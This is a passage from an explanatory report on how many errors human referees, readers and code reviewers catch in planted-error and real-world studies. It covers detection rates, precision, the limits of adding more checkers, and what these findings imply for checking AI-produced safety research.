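# How well people detect errors in research, and what this means for checking AI-produced safety research

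## What counts as an error, and how detection is measured

Researchers check one another's work before and after publication. A journal or conference first sends a manuscript to referees, researchers in the field who judge whether it should be published. After publication, others may rerun the analysis, repeat the study with new data, or write to the editor about a mistake. All of these checks take people time, and AI systems can now write research reports faster than people can read them. The practical question is how many of the serious flaws in such reports human checkers would catch. The answer is important for AI-produced safety research (research on making AI systems safe in which AI does most of the design, experiments, analysis or writing), because developers may rely on the results when they decide whether a system is safe to release.

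The volume of papers already strains the people who handle it. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv, the largest site for posting papers before peer review, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Staff and moderators also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026. Boboris named advanced AI tools as part of the reason, and on 1 October arXiv began to limit how often each person may submit. The limit starts at two papers a month, as the blogger telescoper (2026) relayed. It applies only to the person who submits, so large collaborations can probably get round it by taking turns. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

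None of these figures bears on how many of the papers are wrong. For that, one has to settle what "wrong" covers.

### Kinds of error

*Improving open and rigorous science* strictly defines an error as an action or conclusion that is "demonstrably and unequivocally incorrect". This excludes complaints that a study is dull, unoriginal or badly written. The definition still covers very different kinds of mistakes, which differ most in what a checker would need access to in order to detect them.

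The simplest errors are slips in numbers. *(Errors in statistical tests)3* discusses a chi-square statistic (a measure of how far observed counts depart from expected ones) that was printed as 1.70 instead of 1.07. That error is undesirable but does little harm. The same slip in a relative risk, which compares how often an outcome occurs in two groups, would turn a 7% increase in risk into a 70% increase, and someone might later base a policy analysis on the wrong figure.

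Errors in method occur earlier, when the authors design the study or handle the data. *No short-cut in assessing trial quality* examined the report of an antibiotics trial whose authors had coded some missing values as zero, which made the means and standard deviations wrong. A reader could find problems like this only by reading several parts of the report closely and connecting statements far apart in the text.

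Omissions don't fit the strict definition of an error well, because nothing on the page is false. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering text and some by deleting it, so that detection could be scored against a known answer. From one paper he deleted the passage on preregistration (recording a study plan before collecting data) and the authors' statement that they had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these passages, readers cannot rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only a favorable one, but to catch the error they have to notice that the passages are missing.

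Authors can also run a study properly and then claim too much for it. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* includes a correction to a drug trial whose investigators had called the improvement at one dosage significant when it was not. Reporting that makes a result look stronger or more favourable than the data support is usually called spin, whether or not it was intended.

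Fabricated material does not come from any real source or data. Fake references are the easiest kind to count. The Next Web reported that one paper in 2,828 contained at least one in 2023, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. CERN Courier (2026) mentions a cruder sign of fabrication, a language model's note left in the manuscript with an instruction to fill in the real numbers.

Another kind of error is code that does something other than what the paper describes. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SciCoQA*, collected such mismatches from public code repositories and from attempts to reproduce published work. In one, the paper has a formula that scales and shifts a neural network's internal values by two computed numbers, but the code first squeezes both numbers into the range from 0 to 1, a step missing from the paper. Their definition excludes ordinary bugs. A checker would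 want to find those too, because a methodological mistake in the code can invalidate an experiment and be invisible in the paper, according to *Position* (2026). Referees would struggle to find either kind of problem because, according to *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, they seldom have the data or the code and would not realistically have time to go through them.

Errors of any kind can be more or less severe. Grading severity involves judgement, so even for an agreed set of errors, the number counted as serious depends somewhat on who grades them. The study of trial corrections found 38 errors and graded 6 as major (they affected a primary outcome and so the conclusions), 20 as minor and 12 as trivial. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built an AI checker, a system that uses a large language model to find errors, and ran it on published AI papers. Of the 263 mistakes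 that human experts confirmed, the experts marked 86 as potentially substantive and the checker marked 76, with 62 marked by both.

### Detection rate, false alarms and precision

The detection rate, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of actual errors that a checker reports. A false alarm is a report of an error that does not exist. Precision is the share of a checker's reported errors that are real.

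Detection rate is the share of a paper's errors that a checker finds, and precision is the share of the checker's objections that identify real errors. A checker can do well on one and terribly on the other. Someone who objected to every sentence of a paper would detect every error in those sentences, but the author wouldn't learn which sentences were wrong. A checker who reported only one glaring mistake per paper might never raise a false alarm and still miss most of the errors.

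Precision and the detection rate also have to be measured differently. To measure precision, Bianchi and colleagues had people review each of the 316 flags the checker had raised in 60 published papers. The reviewers confirmed 263 as mistakes, a precision of 83.2%. They didn't need to know which mistakes the checker had missed. Measuring the detection rate requires a known set of mistakes, so the team took five of its own members' papers, made three altered copies of each and planted six mistakes in every copy. The checker found 60% of the 90 planted mistakes.

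Many studies measure either the detection rate or precision (the share of reported errors that are real), but not both. In Litvak's test, the system that caught the most planted errors, 71 of 100, made 512 comments. Some of the other comments must have identified real faults in the original papers, and some were surely false alarms, but nobody sorted them, so the system's precision is unknown. Systems that caught more errors also tended to comment more, which is a reason to be wary of any detection rate reported without a count of false alarms.

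### What gets past a referee

A detection rate does not by itself give the share of flawed papers in what gets published. That depends also on how many papers were flawed at the start and how many sound ones the referees turn away. Suppose that 30% of submitted papers have a serious flaw, that referees stop 30% of the flawed papers, and that they wrongly stop 10% of the sound ones. These inputs are invented. For 1,000 papers they give:

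| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 90 | 70 | 160 |
| Passed | 210 | 630 | 840 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Of the 840 papers that pass, 210 are flawed, which is 25%. In general, if a share f of papers is flawed and referees stop a share d of the flawed papers and a share a of the sound ones, the flawed share among those that pass is

f(1 − d) / [f(1 − d) + (1 − f)(1 − a)]

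or 0.21/0.84 here. All that refereeing has moved the figure from 30% to 25%, at the price of 70 sound papers. To bring it down to 5% with the other inputs unchanged, referees would have to stop about 89% of the flawed papers.

The arithmetic assumes that somebody reads every paper. If referees have time for only half and the rest pass unread, the flawed share among the papers that pass rises to almost 28%. The simplest way a higher volume of papers does harm is by leaving fewer referees per paper, even if those referees are as good as before.

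The table's 30% is invented, but it is close to a measured rate. *Keep calm and carry on* recounts an experiment in which referees for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, found on average about 2.6 to 3 of nine major errors planted in a manuscript. That is a rate per error, though, while the table uses a rate per paper. The rate per paper could be higher, because a manuscript with nine serious errors gives a referee nine chances to stop it, although most flawed papers presumably offer fewer. It could also be lower, because a referee can spot a flaw, think it fixable and recommend publication anyway.

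### Adding more checkers

The obvious remedy for a weak checker is a second one. If each checker finds a given error with probability p, and they err independently, then all k of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one finds it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 30% (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of two checkers finds the error is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%. It rises to 66% with three checkers, 83% with five, and over 90% with seven. Software usability testers have long used models like this to plan their work. Nielsen and Landauer fitted one to 11 studies in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (1993) and proposed using it to work out how many evaluators a project needs.

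The assumption that checkers find errors independently is weak, because some errors are harder than others for everyone. In an extreme case, again invented, half of the errors are visible and each checker finds any one of those with probability 60%, while the other half are invisible to all. Each checker still averages 30%. Two of them together find 84% of the visible half, which is 42% of the total instead of the 51% expected under independence. Five find 49.5% instead of 83%, and adding more checkers can never bring the total above 50%. More generally, if p varies from error to error and is the same for both checkers, the chance that both miss is (1 − average p)² plus the variance of p. In this case the variance is 0.09, which is the gap between 51% and 42%. The formula with a single p is right only when all errors are equally hard to find, and otherwise it overestimates the share of errors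 found.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Engineers had proposed making critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and using a vote among their outputs. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor, and ran every version on a million test cases. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if versions with the same failure rates had failed independently, and on two of those cases eight versions failed.

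Four of the programmers made the same subtle mistake. They compared the cosines of angles as if this were equivalent to comparing the angles, which fails when the computer rounds numbers. Joint failures occurred across the two universities, so a shared classroom does not explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest, as one possible explanation, that some parts of a problem are harder than others for anyone working on it. Their subjects were writing programs, not checking other people's, but if a careful author makes an error because part of the problem is hard, a careful reader may well miss it.

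With AI checkers, the pattern appears in detection itself. Litvak compared eleven systems, counting different settings of the same model separately, and each caught between 30 and 71 of his 100 errors. If they had missed errors independently at those rates, the chance of at least one error escaping all eleven would have been under 2%. Seven escaped, all of them omissions. Pooling the systems still helped a great deal, since together they caught 93 errors. Running the same model three times turned up no additional errors.

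That contrast suggests choosing checkers for their differences. The formula is not even a ceiling. If one checker finds 60% of the statistical errors and none of the others, and a second does the reverse, then with equal numbers of each sort both average 30% and together they find 60%, more than independence allows. (These numbers are invented too.)

### Planted errors and real ones

Almost everything known about detection rates comes from planted errors, because researchers know the full list of errors only when they have planted them. Experimenters also decide how hard the errors are to find. The errors in Litvak's first attempt were too basic to separate good AI systems from bad ones, so he had to write subtler ones. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors at three grades of difficulty. A subtle numerical error might be a second-decimal mismatch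 between abstract and body, a clear one might be a pair of swapped digits, and a blatant one might be percentages that add up to more than 100. For almost every system, average detection rose as the errors became more blatant. A statement that a checker "finds 60% of errors" therefore means little without a description of the errors.

The mix of error types also affects detection scores. Baumgärtner and Gurevych used 92 real mismatches between paper and code and 543 synthetic ones. In 78% of the synthetic cases, the code did something different from the description; the rest were omissions on one side or the other. Among the real cases, the figure was 55%. The models they tested had particular trouble with details left out of the paper, so a score on the synthetic set alone could overstate their ability. The paper in which an error is planted may also have flaws of its own, and a checker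 that reports one of those instead of the planted error is marked as having failed. For this reason, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, planted errors only in papers that had passed peer review.

Audits of published work, by contrast, examine real errors, with their natural mix and difficulty, but only the ones somebody noticed. Even for those, the record is often vague. *The epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis* reviewed 884 retraction notices, the statements with which journals withdraw papers. It traced 42% to problems in acquiring data and 28% to problems in preparing or analysing it, but some of the rest contained no more detail than "serious scientific errors". Public comments on papers are not a safe substitute because, as Xi and colleagues note, the commenters can also be mistaken.

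One can try to estimate how many errors are present from the number found, using a detection rate from a planted-error test. The checker that Bianchi and colleagues built flagged 4.7 mistakes per paper across 2,500 published papers. Multiplying by its precision of 83% and dividing by its detection rate of 60% gives an estimate of about 6.5 real mistakes per paper. This holds only if the checker finds natural errors as readily as planted ones, which nobody has established. Litvak considered a similar correction for each type of error and saw that it fails for types no system ever catches, because it would require dividing by a detection rate of zero.

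Another method, borrowed from ecology, doesn't require planting errors. Ecologists estimate an animal population from how often they recapture animals they have already marked, and the total number of errors can be estimated in the same way from how many errors two independent checkers both find. If each checker finds 30 errors and 9 of these are the same, the estimated total is 30 × 30 / 9 = 100. But the estimate is too low if some errors are invisible to everyone, as half of the 100 errors were in the earlier invented example. There, each checker would again find about 30, all from the visible half, and about 18 would be the same. The estimate would be about 50, and neither checker could tell that there were another 50.

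## Experiments with planted errors in journal manuscripts

Between 1998 and 2010, medical researchers and journal editors ran several experiments in which they planted errors in manuscripts and measured how many the referees reported. On average, the referees reported between a quarter and a third of the serious errors.

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) tested whether referees review a paper better when they don't know who wrote it or when they have to sign their reports. They added eight weaknesses to a paper the *BMJ* had accepted and sent it to 420 referees, who were grouped by whether they saw the authors' names and whether they had to sign. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. The group averages ranged only from 1.7 to 2.1, so neither change made a detectable difference. However, hiding the authors' names may have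 made referees more lenient, because those who didn't know the authors had about half the odds of recommending rejection.

In the same year Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, described a test of all 262 reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Their manuscript reported a trial that never took place, in which the drug propranolol relieved the pain of migraine. It contained 10 major and 13 minor errors. The journal got 203 reviews back. The reviewers missed two thirds of the major errors, and 68% of them did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions. Reviewers who judged the paper more harshly had found more of the errors:

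| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17.3% | 11.8% |
| Revise | 67 | 29.6% | 22.0% |
| Reject | 117 | 39.1% | 25.2% |

People who saw fewer errors had a higher opinion of the paper. But even those who wanted to reject it named fewer than four of the ten major errors on average.

The largest experiment was a trial of training with about 600 volunteer *BMJ* referees, described in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004). The researchers took three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names, changed the titles and added nine major and five minor errors to each. The trials compared ways of organising clinical work, such as handling medical records, so that referees from any specialty could judge them. Referees received the papers one at a time over several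 months, with the journal's usual guidance, and knew that the papers were part of a study. Two researchers who didn't know which referee had written which review then counted the major errors each review mentioned, and their counts agreed closely.

The *BMJ* detection rate quoted earlier comes from this trial. Of the nine major errors, referees found on average 2.58 in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, according to the team's later analysis, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008). They did worse on the five minor errors, finding on average between 0.85 and 1.09, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. In 2026 researchers gave the same manuscripts to AI models. The results are in the section on AI checkers.

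Referees varied widely around these averages. If all of them had been equally able and had found each major error independently with a probability of 29%, the standard deviation of their scores on the first paper would have been about 1.4 errors, but it was 1.9. Similarly, if every referee in the earlier *BMJ* experiment had had a 25% chance of finding each of the eight weaknesses, about 10% would have found none, but 16% found none. Some referees evidently contributed much less than others, whether from lack of skill or lack of effort. An editor who relies on one or two reports therefore risks getting them from referees who find few errors.

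The errors also differed in how easy they were to find. In all three of the Schroter papers, referees most often caught biased randomisation, meaning that something other than chance affected which treatment people got. More than 60% of the referees who rejected a paper noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. Referees were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context. Because referees tend to miss the same errors, a second or third referee would add less than the independence formula predicts.

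### The effect of training

Referees may miss errors because nobody has taught them what to look for, so Schroter and colleagues tested whether a short course would help. Between the first and second papers, they invited one group of referees to a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a randomised trial, posted a self-taught package based on the same material to another group, and gave a control group no training.

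On the second paper, two to three months later, the control group found 2.13 major errors, the workshop group 2.96 and the self-taught group 3.14. Training helped referees find at most about one more of the nine errors, and they still missed about two thirds of them. Editors also rated the reviews from 1 to 5, and the self-taught group scored 2.85 and the control group 2.56. That difference of 0.29 was below the 0.4 that the team had set before the trial as the smallest difference that would matter to an editor. About four in five of the trained referees who gave an opinion had expected their reviews to improve.

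On the third paper, about six months after the second, the trained groups' lead in errors found was no longer statistically significant. Both trained groups found slightly more major errors than before, 3.37 in the self-taught group and 3.18 in the workshop group, so the averages don't show that they had forgotten what they learned. The gap narrowed because the control group's average rose further, from 2.13 to 2.71. Practice may have helped the untrained referees catch up, or the weaker ones may have dropped out. The third paper also contained different errors, and the averages alone are not enough to separate these explanations.

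One effect of training lasted, as self-taught referees continued to recommend rejection more often than the control group. Of the self-taught referees, 92% recommended rejecting the second paper and 91% the third, compared with 76% and 74% of the control group. Rejection was the right verdict on these papers, but the team sent out no sound manuscript for comparison, so it is unclear whether the training made referees better at telling good papers from bad or simply harsher.

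Other attempts to train referees have done no better. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) pooled four randomised trials, including this one, with 616 referees. The training included workshops, written feedback from editors and mentoring by a senior referee. It had no overall effect on the quality of reports, although the results varied considerably between trials and many participants dropped out. The pooled measure was also a general quality score, which may not change even when referees find one or two more errors.

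### From missed errors to accepted papers

Editors ultimately care whether a bad paper gets through, and referees were better at rejecting bad papers than at finding the errors in them. In the migraine experiment, 59% of the reviewers who made a recommendation chose rejection, while reviewers found about 34% of the major errors. About three quarters of the untrained *BMJ* referees rejected the second and third papers, while finding 24% and 30% of the major errors in them.

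The main reason is probably that each manuscript contained so many errors. If a referee has an independent 30% chance of noticing each error, they have a 96% chance of noticing at least one out of nine, but only a 30% chance of noticing a lone one. The high rejection rates are therefore weak evidence of how referees would treat a competent paper with a single fatal mistake, which is arguably more dangerous because nothing else in it would make a reader suspicious. The detection rate per error is a better guide for such a paper, though an imperfect one. A lone error might be easier to find because no others compete for the referee's attention, or harder because the rest of the paper inspires confidence.

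Rejection rates are also hard to interpret without knowing how often the same referees would reject sound work. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that 30% of submissions are flawed and referees reject 75% of those. If they also reject 10% of the sound papers, about 11% of the papers that pass are flawed. If they reject half of the sound papers, about 18% of the papers that pass are flawed. We can't tell these cases apart using the Schroter trial, because all three of its manuscripts deserved rejection.

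The journalist John Bohannon tested whole journals instead of individual referees. In 2013 he published the results of sending a series of fake papers with fatal scientific flaws to hundreds of journals that charge authors for publication. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that the journals that accepted them included some from established publishers such as Sage, Elsevier and Wolters Kluwer, as well as some from publishers already notorious for printing anything. An acceptance doesn't show which of a journal's checks failed. The referees may have missed the flaws, the editor may have ignored their reports, or nobody may have read the paper. Bohannon also didn't test subscription journals, so his results can't show whether they would have done better. His results are evidence about the worst parts of the publishing system, and they do little to help estimate what a referee who reads a paper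 will find.

### Errors noticed but not reported

All of the detection rates above count the errors that referees wrote down, and referees may notice more than they write. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, raised this objection from experience. She had reviewed a *BMJ* manuscript with eight planted errors, unaware that it was part of an experiment. She told the journal that the paper had a number of fatal flaws and would probably never be publishable. She listed three of them and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted fuller comments for the authors, but they never asked. She thought many other referees would have done the same, so a low count of errors might reflect a sensible use of time.

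Richard Smith, the *BMJ*'s editor at the time of the experiment, had cited it as evidence that peer review doesn't work. He answered that, as far as he could remember, other referees had not behaved as Greenhalgh did, and that the journal had run similar studies more than once. His memory may not be strong evidence, because in Times Higher Education's *Slay peer review ‘sacred cow’, says former BMJ chief* (2015) he says there were 300 referees and 20% found nothing, while the original figures were 420 and 16%. Schroter and colleagues conceded that some referees may have stopped looking once they had found enough to condemn a paper.

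The breakdown by recommendation gives a better test. If early stopping explained most of the missing errors, the referees who recommended rejection would have reported the fewest, because they had the best reason to stop. Instead, they reported more errors than the other referees in both the migraine experiment and the *BMJ* training trial. The 82 reviewers who recommended that *Annals of Emergency Medicine* accept or revise the migraine paper named about 27% of the major errors. As far as their verdicts show, they had found no fatal flaw that would have made them stop, and reviewers who ask for revisions normally say what needs revising. The 27% figure is somewhat too low as a measure of referees in general, since people who overlook errors are more likely to be lenient. But these reviewers made up two fifths of the total, and Greenhalgh's explanation doesn't fit them.

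Early stopping can explain only part of the low detection rate. Suppose, unrealistically, that each of the 117 reviewers who rejected the migraine paper had noticed all ten major errors but left most of them out of the review. The average detection rate would then be 70% instead of 34%. If they had noticed six of the ten, which is more plausible, it would be about 47%. So early stopping could make the published rates well below the true ones, but reviewers would still have missed a large share of serious errors.

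A referee who dislikes a result may also search harder for errors that would justify rejecting it. Emerson and colleagues tested for this in 2010, in an experiment that the European Association of Science Editors summarises in *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*. They wrote two versions of a report on a randomised trial, with identical methods sections. In one the main finding was positive, and in the other there was no difference between the treatments. The 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals who took part were more likely to recommend the positive version for publication, reported fewer errors in it and gave its methods higher marks.

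It is unclear whether those reviewers missed errors in the positive version or noticed them and didn't report them. Either way, the editor would not have learned about them. The comparison is also more reliable than the detection rates, because the usual objections, that the papers are artificial and the referees are busy, apply equally to both versions. In practice, errors are most likely to get through review in papers with positive findings, which people are also most likely to act on.

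### Readers who went looking for errors

Greenhalgh complained more broadly that the *BMJ* treated refereeing as a technical job of spotting errors rather than a matter of interpretation and judgement. Smith replied that some of the planted errors did concern interpretation. Still, the journal had asked the referees for a review, not a list of every error, and people might find far more errors if asked to look for them.

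Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, gave readers that instruction. They used a published report on a stem-cell treatment for heart failure, which contained 39 known discrepancies, or pairs of statements that cannot both be true. The errors were real, not planted. In a group of 200 patients, for example, each patient is half a per cent, so the report's figure of 18.1% is impossible. The team asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to examine the tables and figures for such problems. On average they found 4.7% of the discrepancies, and 62% found none. Nobody noticed that one table implied that a patient had a negative score on a heart-failure severity scale that has no negative values.

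That result is worse than anything in the refereeing experiments, but it isn't a fair measure of what referees can do. Half of the readers were medical students, and among those who recorded their time, the typical reader spent 20 minutes. Many of the discrepancies were small arithmetic errors that a referee might reasonably ignore. Despite the instruction, only 30% of readers later described looking for discrepancies in both of the main tables, and many had been reading for the conclusions as usual. Experience and time helped a little. Readers who had published research and spent at least the median time found 11.5% of the discrepancies. One person found 26 of the 39, so a determined reader could find most of them.

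Readers whose only task was to find discrepancies did much better in *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*. Three scientists each read the same 100 trial reports, and a senior scientist checked their work. Together the four found 479 discrepancies. All three of the first readers found 69 of these, and only one of them found each of another 299. On average, each of the three found only about 46% of the total, and the true rate is lower if all four missed some. The three readers spent a median of 23 minutes on a report, hardly longer than Cole's readers, but the papers differed, which makes a direct comparison risky. Giving people the single task of finding errors probably does raise detection.

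### Who took part, and how far the results reach

In most of these experiments, many referees did not take part. Only 53% of the referees whom Godlee, Gale and Martyn approached sent a report, and 48% of those whom Schroter and colleagues assessed for their trial agreed to join. The limited evidence suggests that the missing referees would have found fewer errors than those who took part, rather than being busy experts who would have found the most. In the Schroter trial, the referees who quit after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, against 2.67 for those who continued, and had recommended rejection less often. The averages for the later papers therefore come from the better referees and may overstate how many errors referees usually find. Journal editors also have to rely on whoever agrees to review.

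People who know they are in an experiment might also make less effort because no real publication depends on it, or more because someone is watching. Some of the Schroter referees searched the literature and recognised the articles behind the manuscripts. A few of them assumed that a published paper must be sound, while others guessed that someone had tampered with it and looked harder. Godlee, Gale and Martyn anticipated this problem and included a group that did not know about the study and received the manuscript in the journal's normal way. They found no significant difference in performance between the groups, although they reported only a combined average, 1.9, for this group and the matching one that did know.

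It is harder to say how far the results extend beyond medicine. Nearly all the manuscripts reported clinical trials, and a referee who knows little about trials might be excellent at reviewing other kinds of study. But clinical trials have well-established standards, and Schroter and colleagues described their three papers as straightforward. Referees in a younger field, with less agreement about methods, might find fewer errors. The experiments are also old, and journals have since made more use of checklists and specialist statistical referees, whose effects are discussed in a later section.

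For these reasons, we cannot assume that the figure of about 30% holds in other fields. It is safer to conclude that a single competent referee, reading in the ordinary way, will often miss a serious error in the manuscript. This held across two journals, five manuscripts and about a thousand referees, and neither early stopping nor the choice of participants comes close to fully explaining it. Readers could also detect the planted errors from the manuscript alone, which is often not true of errors in data or code.

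## Experiments with planted faults in software code

In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's proposed change to a program and comments on it before the project accepts it. Researchers have planted faults in such changes, much as the *BMJ* planted errors in manuscripts. The results are easier to interpret because running the program can often settle a dispute about code, while people can keep disagreeing about whether a trial's analysis was appropriate. Code review also resembles part of the work of checking AI safety research, much of which consists of programs that train models, test them and compute scores. A fault in that code can produce a false finding.

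The experiments below used security vulnerabilities, which are faults that let someone misuse a program. A program with a vulnerability usually works normally for honest users, so nothing draws the reviewer's attention to it. Many flaws in research are also hard to notice because the analysis still runs and produces a plausible number.

### Finding vulnerabilities with and without a prompt

Reviewers miss vulnerabilities even when security is all they are asked to check. Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. None of the developers found all seven, and the more experienced ones were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so part of the difference between strong and weak reviewers may be how readily they report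 a problem.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, tested whether developers lack the knowledge to find vulnerabilities or just aren't looking for them. They asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' vacations. Every version of the code failed to check something a user had entered. For 80 reviewers, the code copied an employee's ID straight into a database command, so an attacker could enter a command instead of an ID. This flaw, called SQL injection, is a standard textbook example. For the other 66, the code let an employee buy a negative number of vacation days, and so receive money instead of paying it.

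Of the 80 reviewers, 52 (65%) found the SQL injection, but only 14 of 66 (21%) found the unchecked number. The two faults have the same cause and a similar fix. The most likely reason for the gap is that reviewers had seen SQL injection before, and many of those who found it said they had.

The team then told the reviewers that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and asked those who had missed it to look again. Of the remaining 28, 13 found the SQL injection, and of the remaining 52, 7 found the unchecked number. The other 60 never found the fault in their code. No group reread the code without this warning, so some of the gain may have come from reading it twice. But the code also contained an ordinary bug that 70 people had missed, and nobody found it on the second look. Either a second reading alone does little, or people looking for vulnerabilities ignore other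 bugs.

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested a prompt that asked reviewers to look for security problems without telling them that there were any. Such a prompt could be used in practice, where reviewers don't know whether there is anything to find. The researchers randomly divided 150 people into four groups, who all reviewed the same 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code wrote users' login details to an error log and protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break. Two of the groups received a checklist as well as the prompt, one with 22 items and the other with only the seven relevant to this code. Both checklists included items that pointed to the two flaws.

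| Group | Reviewers | Found the logged details | Found the outdated algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Prompt | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Prompt and 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Prompt and 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

*Less is More* describes the prompted reviewers as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures), not of probabilities. Counting both flaws together, the unprompted reviewers made 8 of a possible 66 detections (12%) and the prompted ones made 127 of 234 (54%), so the prompted reviewers were about four and a half times as likely to find a given flaw. This is still a far larger effect than training had in the *BMJ* trial, and prompting takes almost no effort.

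Early stopping, which complicated the refereeing experiments, doesn't explain the result. The prompt still made a significant difference when Braz and colleagues counted everyone who had found one flaw as having found both.

The prompt probably works because reviewers otherwise don't think about security. Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, surveyed 182 developers and first asked what kinds of issue they look for when reviewing. Only 9 mentioned security, but after the survey raised the subject, 111 said they always consider it. People's own accounts are evidently a poor guide to what they check.

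The checklists, even the one tailored to the code, did not raise detection by a statistically significant amount. But with about 40 people in each group, a real increase of 10 or 15 percentage points might not have reached significance. Some participants ignored the checklist or read it only after they had finished. Others didn't know enough to use it, including one who saw that the code used MD5 and thought it was a good choice.

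Even with a prompt, reviewers missed nearly half of the flaws, although two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both. Braz and colleagues measured only whether people found the planted flaws, not how many false alarms they raised. The pattern in the Edmundson experiment suggests that a prompt may increase false alarms too. The detection rates come from volunteers who finished an online exercise, and most of the 522 people who opened it did not finish. The comparison between groups is more reliable than the rates because Braz and colleagues assigned the prompt at random.

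### Vulnerabilities that passed review in a real project

Volunteers reading unfamiliar code may behave differently from programmers who are responsible for a product. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, studied code review records from Chromium OS, the open-source project behind the operating system of Google's Chromebooks. They searched the comments in 404,878 reviews for 105 words related to security, read the likely cases, and confirmed 516 reviews in which somebody had caught a security defect. They also took 239 security defects that the project had later fixed and traced them to 374 reviews in which nobody had caught them.

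It would be a mistake to conclude that reviewers caught 516 out of 890 defects, or 58%. The researchers collected the successes and the failures in different ways, and the failures include only defects that somebody eventually discovered. The data are more useful for comparing types of defect:

| Type of defect | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
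| Failure to release a resource, such as memory | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination of parallel tasks | 109 | 13 |
| Unchecked input | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

Reviewers mostly caught defects visible in a few lines of code and mostly missed those they could have found only by running the program or understanding a larger part of it. The keyword search may exaggerate this contrast, since its list included "race" and "deadlock", which refer to parallel tasks, but not "validate" or "sanitize", which a reviewer might use about unchecked input. Still, the pattern fits the antibiotics trial, where readers had to connect statements far apart in the report to find the errors.

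Paul and colleagues also found nine features that distinguished reviews that caught a defect from reviews that missed one. The strongest predictor of a miss was the number of code folders the change touched. Reviewers were also more likely to miss a defect in a file that had been changed many times or had received many comments. They were more likely to catch one if the review took longer, if the file was complex, if they had done a large share of the file's earlier reviews, or if they and the code's author often reviewed each other's work. When the author had labelled the change as a bug fix, the odds of catching a defect were 4.55 times as high. That label may work like the prompt in the experiments, by leading reviewers to expect a defect.

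The ninth feature was the total number of reviews a reviewer had done. Surprisingly, reviewers who had done more were less likely to catch a defect. Paul and colleagues suggest that busy reviewers may be tired or hurried, or that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach people to find security problems. In the 2021 experiment, by contrast, people who reviewed code more often were more likely to find the vulnerability. Experience seems to be an unreliable way to pick good reviewers.

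The number of reviewers made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence against adding reviewers, because a project may assign more people to changes that are harder to check.

### Estimating the faults that nobody found

The defects missed in Chromium OS were found only later, but it would be more useful to know at the time of a review how many faults remain. Even inspections, a more formal kind of review in which several people study the material, find on average only 57% of the defects in code and design documents, according to a literature review cited in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999). Since 1992, software engineers have used the recapture method described earlier to estimate how many defects an inspection missed (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*).

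Suppose that reviewer A finds 6 faults, reviewer B finds 5, and 3 of these are the same. A has found 3 of B's 5 faults, or 60%. If A finds 60% of all the faults, and that comes to 6, there must be 10 in total. In general, if A finds a faults, B finds b, and m of them are the same, the estimated total is

a × b / m

or 6 × 5 / 3 = 10. Together the reviewers have found 6 + 5 − 3 = 8 different faults, so an estimated 2 remain.

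With so few faults, small changes in the overlap matter a lot. If A and B had shared only 2 faults, the estimate would be 15, with 6 remaining. If they had shared 4, it would be 7.5, with less than one remaining. And if they had shared none, the formula would require dividing by zero. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated inspections by two people and compared six versions of the method. The best guide to whether a second inspection was worthwhile was

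(a + 1)(b + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

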